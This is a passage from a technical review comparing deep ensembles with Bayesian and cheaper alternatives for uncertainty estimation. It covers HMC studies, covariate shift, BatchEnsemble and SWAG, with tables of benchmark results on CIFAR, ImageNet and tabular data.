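where ε is the step size and k measures the similarity of two members, shrinking as they move apart. The first term in the brackets is ordinary training, which moves the member towards higher posterior probability. The fraction estimates how steeply the density of members rises around it, and subtracting it pushes the member away from crowded places. The two terms balance when the members are spread out in proportion to the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the method converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity.

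Very different weights can produce the same predictions, so repulsion between weights may do little to make the predictions differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion between predictions. On their toy regression, only the versions with repulsion between predictions came close to HMC.

Results on images were mixed. The team used each ensemble's uncertainty to separate ordinary images from OOD ones, scoring the separation from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, repulsion between predictions raised the score from 0.958 to 0.971. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the score from 0.843 to about 0.79 and accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9% at best. Repulsion between weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly, to 85.9%, but did not improve the detection score. A guarantee for infinitely many members is evidently a poor guide to how a small ensemble will perform.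 The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits the later finding by Abe and colleagues that rewarding disagreement often harms large classifiers.

### An explanation without a posterior

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a frequentist account, based on how much predictions would vary if one repeated the data collection and the training. They measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of predictive uncertainty that more data could remove, as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is zero when all the networks agree.

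Their estimate comes from a form of bootstrap that gives the training examples random weights, so that no example drops out entirely. They prove that with enough data the estimate approaches the Bayesian value. They split it into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to randomness in training, such as the network's initial weights. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it can capture only the part due to randomness in training.

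In tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin lesions and news articles, the training part was larger than the data part. The data part's average size ranged from 0.21 times that of the training part on CIFAR-10 to 0.55 times on skin lesions. The uncertainty that ordinary deep ensembles measured was 83% to 94% of the training part. Together these ratios imply that ensembles captured very roughly 54% to 78% of the full estimate.

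The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data determine a single best parameter setting. If training always found that setting, the random start would make no difference and the training part would be zero. In the experiments on real networks, the training part dominates, so the proof does not establish that it measures Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

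### The direct test

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, including Wilson, ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and every step used the whole training set. The run used as much computation as more than 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. The researchers intended it as a scientific tool, not a practical method.

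The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, including an ensemble of 50 networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving around the posterior. The cyclical sampler adds momentum to SGLD and repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. Agreement is the share of images on which a method's top prediction matches HMC's. The HMC row compares one HMC run with two others.

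| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, ordinary | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble (M = 50) | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
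| Cyclical sampler | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% | 80.9% |

On ordinary images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and assigned more probability to the correct answers. The ensemble's predictions matched HMC's better than those of variational inference did, and about as well as SGLD's. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's complaint about which methods get called Bayesian, since variational inference usually is. But the match is loose, because the ensemble gave a different answer from HMC on 8.5% of ordinary images, which is a lot when HMC itself was wrong on only about 10%.

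The HMC runs also suggest that different functions need not lie in separate basins. For most test images, a single run captured the variety of predictions nearly as well as several runs from different starts. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains connected regions with high functional diversity, which a Gaussian around one solution misses. Training from separate starts takes relatively little compute, but it is not the only way to find different functions.

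HMC was the worst method at classifying corrupted images of familiar classes. It was 6 points less accurate than the ensemble, and under strong corruption even a single network beat it. However, it was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising OOD images, with detection scores of 0.857 against 0.853 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against 0.853 on house numbers.

HMC did not lead on the corrupted images, as it should have if closeness to the posterior were enough to make a method robust. Among the methods that need less compute, the cyclical sampler matched HMC best on these images, but SGLD was more accurate. Closeness to the posterior therefore cannot by itself explain why ensembles did well in the 2019 benchmark. However, no test can prove that HMC has converged. The team found no sign in the predictions that it had failed to converge, though the separate runs had not fully mixed in weight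 space.

### Why a better average can do worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, pixels near the corners are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to them are multiplied by zero, so they never affect the training loss. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and BMA draws them at random from the prior.

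This is harmless until noise makes those pixels non-zero. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of α and 100 of these pixels rise to 0.5, the random weights disturb each first-layer unit by an amount with a standard deviation of α√(100 × 0.5²) = 5α. Averaging would cancel these disturbances in a linear model, but it generally does not in a neural network because the units respond non-linearly.

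By contrast, ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives these weights to zero, because shrinking them doesn't worsen the fit to the training data. The network then ignores the pixels. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so it has the same protection.

The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, as when neighbouring pixels have a fixed relation. The team checked this on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise reduced BMA's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, BMA was 44% accurate on the most heavily pixelated images, compared with 69% for a single network.

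The team also designed a prior that keeps weights small in the directions where the data hardly vary. This made BMA competitive with deep ensembles on many of the tests, which supports the explanation. But BMA still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. HMC takes so much computation that these experiments were limited to small networks.

The protection depends on the weight penalty. Izmailov and colleagues note that without it, the idle weights stay at their random starting values. The explanation therefore applies to ensembles trained with a weight penalty, but not necessarily to every ensemble that follows the 2017 recipe.

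Wilson and Izmailov, who co-wrote both HMC studies, acknowledge in their post that a more faithful approximation to BMA can harm generalisation, and that deep ensembles can do better than exact BMA when training and test data come from related but different distributions. They still describe ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference, and used that view to develop MultiSWAG, which also samples around each member's solution. But on their own evidence, ensembles are robust partly because of how they differ from BMA.

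## Can the same benefit be had for less?

Methods that use fewer computing resources provide part of the benefit. On images, a hundred predictions sampled around one trained network usually perform about as well as a deep ensemble of one to six networks. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, matched deep ensembles on small tabular datasets, but its results on images conflict.

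A deep ensemble of M members takes M times as much computation to train and run as one network, and M times as much storage. Training or running the members in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total computation. Most alternatives reduce one or two of these three requirements and leave the rest unchanged or even increase them. Distillation, for example, trains one network to imitate a finished ensemble. This removes the extra storage and prediction computation, but the ensemble still has to be trained first.

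### What is a cheaper method worth?

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) rated methods that use less compute than deep ensembles by the number of independently trained networks an ensemble needs to match their NLL on ordinary test images. A method that scores halfway between two-member and three-member ensembles counts as 2.5 members. To build this scale, the team trained more than a thousand networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and another 50 on ImageNet.

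"Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning" applied temperature scaling to every method before scoring it, because differences in temperature alone could change the ranking. This puts the methods on equal terms, but the scores then don't show how well calibrated an ensemble is without adjustment. After scaling, a single network came close to Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference on most of the CIFAR-10 architectures.

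The table shows how many deep ensemble members it took to match 100 sampled networks. VGG-16 is an older image architecture. A snapshot ensemble comes from one long training run in which the learning rate repeatedly falls to near zero and jumps back up. The user saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. The cyclical sampler resembles the one in the HMC comparison.

| Method (100 samples) | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
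|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | – | 1.1 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Cyclical sampler | 10.5 | 6.0 | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 6.2 |

Methods that stay near one solution gain little from more samples, while those that move between solutions keep improving. But even the best of these methods usually needs several times as many networks at prediction time to match a deep ensemble.

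Snapshots reduce training in some cases. Each cycle took 40 epochs, against 300 for an independently trained ResNet-110. On CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots took 4,000 epochs and matched 32.6 independently trained networks, which would have taken about 9,800. On CIFAR-100, the same number of snapshots matched only 6.2 networks, which would have taken about 1,900 epochs. On average, Ashukha and colleagues found that methods of this kind needed two to five times fewer training epochs on these datasets, but up to 25 times more computation at prediction time. A poor choice of learning rate or cycle length could eliminate the reduction in training.

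Test-time augmentation needs no extra training or storage. The user makes several randomly cropped or mirrored copies of an image, runs them all through one network, and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, a single network using this method came close to a deep ensemble with one member per copy. Random crops vary less on CIFAR, where the images are much smaller. Ten copies lowered a ResNet-110's temperature-scaled NLL on CIFAR from 0.150 to 0.134, while an ensemble of ten networks reached 0.112. The method still takes one forward pass per copy. The aggressive crops usually used for ImageNet also worsened the calibration of deep ensembles, so augmentation improved their NLL only after temperature scaling.

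All these figures come from ordinary test data. They do not show how many members a method is worth under dataset shift.

### Sharing most of the weights

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, attacked the storage cost. In each layer, all members share one weight matrix W, and member i uses

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, and rᵢ and sᵢ are two vectors that belong to that member alone. The weight from input a to output b is the shared weight times entry a of rᵢ times entry b of sᵢ. Training adjusts the shared matrix and all the vectors together.

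For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five full copies hold 5,000,000 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1,000,000 shared weights and five pairs of 1,000-entry vectors, for a total of 1,010,000.

A member can multiply the inputs by rᵢ, apply W, and multiply the outputs by sᵢ, which gives the same result as building its own matrix. A graphics processor can therefore handle all members in one batch. But this batch contains M copies of every input, so the arithmetic at prediction time is still about M times that of one network. BatchEnsemble saves time only if the processor has spare capacity. Wen and colleagues found that a BatchEnsemble with four members made predictions about three times faster than four separate networks.

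BatchEnsemble also takes more compute to train than a single network. If the batch size stays the same, each of four members trains on only a quarter of each batch, so BatchEnsemble was trained for 375 epochs instead of 250.

The original tests used a wide 32-layer ResNet and four members.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.3% | 78.3% | 0.033 | 0.093 |
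| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7% | 78.9% | 0.029 | 0.090 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.9% | 80.3% | 0.024 | 0.089 |
| Deep ensemble (M = 4) | 96.3% | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.068 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain over a single network on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. It was almost as well calibrated as the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it achieved only 16% of the deep ensemble's improvement in expected calibration error. It was also more accurate than a deep ensemble of four smaller networks, which scored 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.1% on CIFAR-100 and used slightly more memory in total. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as dropout and better calibrated under strong corruption. Combining BatchEnsemble with dropout brought the results close to those of a deep ensemble.

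### Are the members different enough?

Each member has only two vectors of its own per layer, which greatly limits how its weights can differ from the other members'. If wₐᵦ is the weight from input a to output b, then for any two inputs and two outputs of a layer, the ratio w₁₁w₂₂ / (w₁₂w₂₁) is the same in every member, because the entries of rᵢ and sᵢ cancel. More generally, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* proves that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can represent have measure zero among those possible for separate networks, so a random choice of separate networks would almost never be one of them. The proof concerns only weights, however, and members with restricted weights could still make different predictions.

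BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed on CIFAR-10. The study measured disagreement by Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Fort and colleagues had. The divergence was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for a deep ensemble on ordinary images, 0.008 and 0.176 on strongly corrupted ones, and 0.010 and 0.277 on images of house numbers.

BatchEnsemble's predictions were close to a single network's. On ordinary images, its NLL was 0.230, compared with 0.237 for the single network and 0.152 for the deep ensemble. Under strong corruption, its accuracy was 54.7% and its ECE was 0.308, compared with 55.8% and 0.323 for the single network. In a test on MNIST with a three-layer network, its members' weights pointed in almost the same direction, and their predictions almost never differed, even on shifted and OOD inputs.

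This contradicts the 2020 results. The 2026 study used a smaller network and trained it for only 75 epochs, and its authors suspect that much of the earlier gain came from greater capacity. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same width. That network trained for fewer epochs than BatchEnsemble, but dropout trained for as long as BatchEnsemble and gained much less on CIFAR-100.

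The amount of training data may matter too. Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than separate networks when trained on all of CIFAR-10, but about as much with half of it or less. With a tenth of the data, BatchEnsemble reached 76.75% accuracy and the deep ensemble 76.77%, while a single network reached 69.4%. With all the data, BatchEnsemble gained less than half as much as the deep ensemble. The team's explanation is that a network trained on little data stays close to its starting weights, so the members' initial differences survive training.

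*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* gives the most favourable recent evidence. It compared ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series, using small networks with 32-unit layers. BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were generally about as good as the deep ensemble's. BatchEnsemble had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score at predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It also had the lowest NLL on both time series. It reduced the parameter count by less than in the 1,000 × 1,000 example, because the vectors make up a larger share of the parameters in a small layer. On the census data, the single network had 4,610 parameters, BatchEnsemble 7,584 and the deep ensemble 46,100.

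The study also tested dataset shift by moving extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. On Californian house prices, the deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble both had a root mean squared error of about 0.18, while the error of dropout and the single network rose to about 0.54. Disagreement between members contributed 0.386 to the deep ensemble's predicted variance but only 0.073 to BatchEnsemble's. Both ensembles had a mean squared error of about 0.03, so even BatchEnsemble's smaller variance was more than large enough on average, and its members differed enough to be useful in this test.

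The tabular team suggests that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, make it harder for BatchEnsemble's members to diverge. They concede that this does not explain the failure on MNIST, where the network had no convolutions. A shortage of data does not explain the success on the census records either, since there were nearly 49,000 of them. Anyone who wants to use BatchEnsemble would be safest measuring how much its members disagree on the task at hand, which the image study also recommends reporting.

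### Sampling around each member

BatchEnsemble saves mainly on storage, whereas SWAG saves on training. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and keep training it at a constant, fairly high learning rate. The weights do not settle but wander around the solution. SWAG records them at regular intervals, typically once per epoch, and fits a Gaussian to them. The user then draws networks from this Gaussian and averages their predictions:

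w = w̄ + σ ∘ z₁/√2 + D z₂/√(2(K − 1))

Here w̄ is the average of the recorded weights, and σ holds each weight's standard deviation. The columns of D are the last K deviations from the running average, and z₁ and z₂ are drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution. The σ term varies each weight independently, while the D term moves many weights together in directions that training has taken, which a Gaussian with independent weights cannot do.

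Drawing a new network takes no further training, but SWAG must store the K deviations, the average squared weights and w̄. With K = 20, as in the tests by Ashukha and colleagues, this takes as much space as 22 networks, though it can be kept in ordinary memory rather than on the graphics processor. Each draw also needs its own prediction pass. If the network uses batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals by averages over the data, the user must recompute those averages for every draw. In the table above, the 100 draws were worth between 2.0 and 5.9 members, so SWAG needed more storage and more prediction passes than that many members would.

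MultiSWAG combines the two approaches. To average within basins as well as between them, Wilson and Izmailov fitted a SWAG Gaussian around each member of a deep ensemble and drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of blur, they reported a lower NLL than for deep ensembles with the same number of independently trained members. But MultiSWAG needs more computation and storage for prediction than a deep ensemble with the same number of trained networks. With five members and 20 draws each, it requires 100 passes per input instead of five and, with K = 20, storage for the equivalent of 110 networks instead of five.

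### Does sampling help a large ensemble?

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether sampling around each member still helps as the ensemble grows. They used two image datasets, one of sentences from film reviews, and one of molecules whose energy the network had to predict. With two architectures for CIFAR-10, this made five pairs of model and dataset. They trained each model 30 times from different random starts and combined the trained networks at random into ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

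The team compared plain ensembles with four variants. The first replaces each member's weights with their SWAG average and does no sampling. The second uses full SWAG. The third, the last-layer Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian only to the final layer's weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. The fourth uses a normalising flow, a learned transformation, to turn that Gaussian into a more flexible distribution.

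The table gives each method's average rank on predictive density, which for classification is the NLL with its sign reversed. A rank of 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network or ensemble | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Averaged weights, no sampling | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
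| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

SWAG ranked best for a single network, while plain ensembles ranked best from ten members on, though by small margins. With the smaller CIFAR-10 architecture, SWAG lowered a single network's NLL from 0.222 to 0.180, almost as much as adding a second member did (0.175). At 20 members, SWAG had an NLL of 0.143 and the plain ensemble 0.139. The exception was the molecule data, where SWAG kept a slight lead over plain ensembles, but averaging the weights without sampling did better still. Part of SWAG's benefit therefore seems to come from moving to a better central solution rather than from sampling around it.

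Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. More draws did not help, because performance had levelled off by 200. Weighting the members unequally did not help either, because the weights fitted to validation data came out almost exactly equal.

A more promising explanation is that the team had tuned each Gaussian to make its own member well calibrated. Wu and Gales had found that averaging calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble. The results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. SWAG lowered a single network's ECE from 0.066 to 0.020, but with 20 members, the SWAG ensemble's ECE was 0.079, compared with 0.049 for the plain ensemble. When the team shrank all the Gaussians by a common factor, predictive density improved in almost every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat the plain ensemble, most clearly at five and ten members. Tuning the members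 jointly might therefore recover some of the benefit.

The team also points to how crude the approximations are. SWAG and the Laplace method assume a Gaussian posterior, and both last-layer methods ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers. Poorly chosen priors could be another cause.

Sampling kept a small advantage in OOD detection even in ensembles of 10 and 20, but it usually made predictions on ordinary data worse. Which variant detected OOD inputs best depended on the dataset and the model. These tests used inputs from other datasets, not blurred versions of familiar images, so they do not contradict Wilson and Izmailov's result on corrupted CIFAR-10. They also do not cover ensembles of large pretrained models, because the team trained its language networks from scratch to save computation.

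For users with enough memory, Jordahn and colleagues recommend adding plain members, which need no extra tuning and usually take much less computation to run than SWAG ensembles. Where memory allows only one or a few networks, they suggest the last-layer Laplace approximation. It stores extra numbers only for the final layer, and its draws reuse the earlier layers' output, so each network processes an input only once. On CIFAR-100 it reduced a single network's ECE from 0.066 to 0.025, but its NLL only from 1.022 to 0.997. A second trained member reduced the NLL to 0.885.
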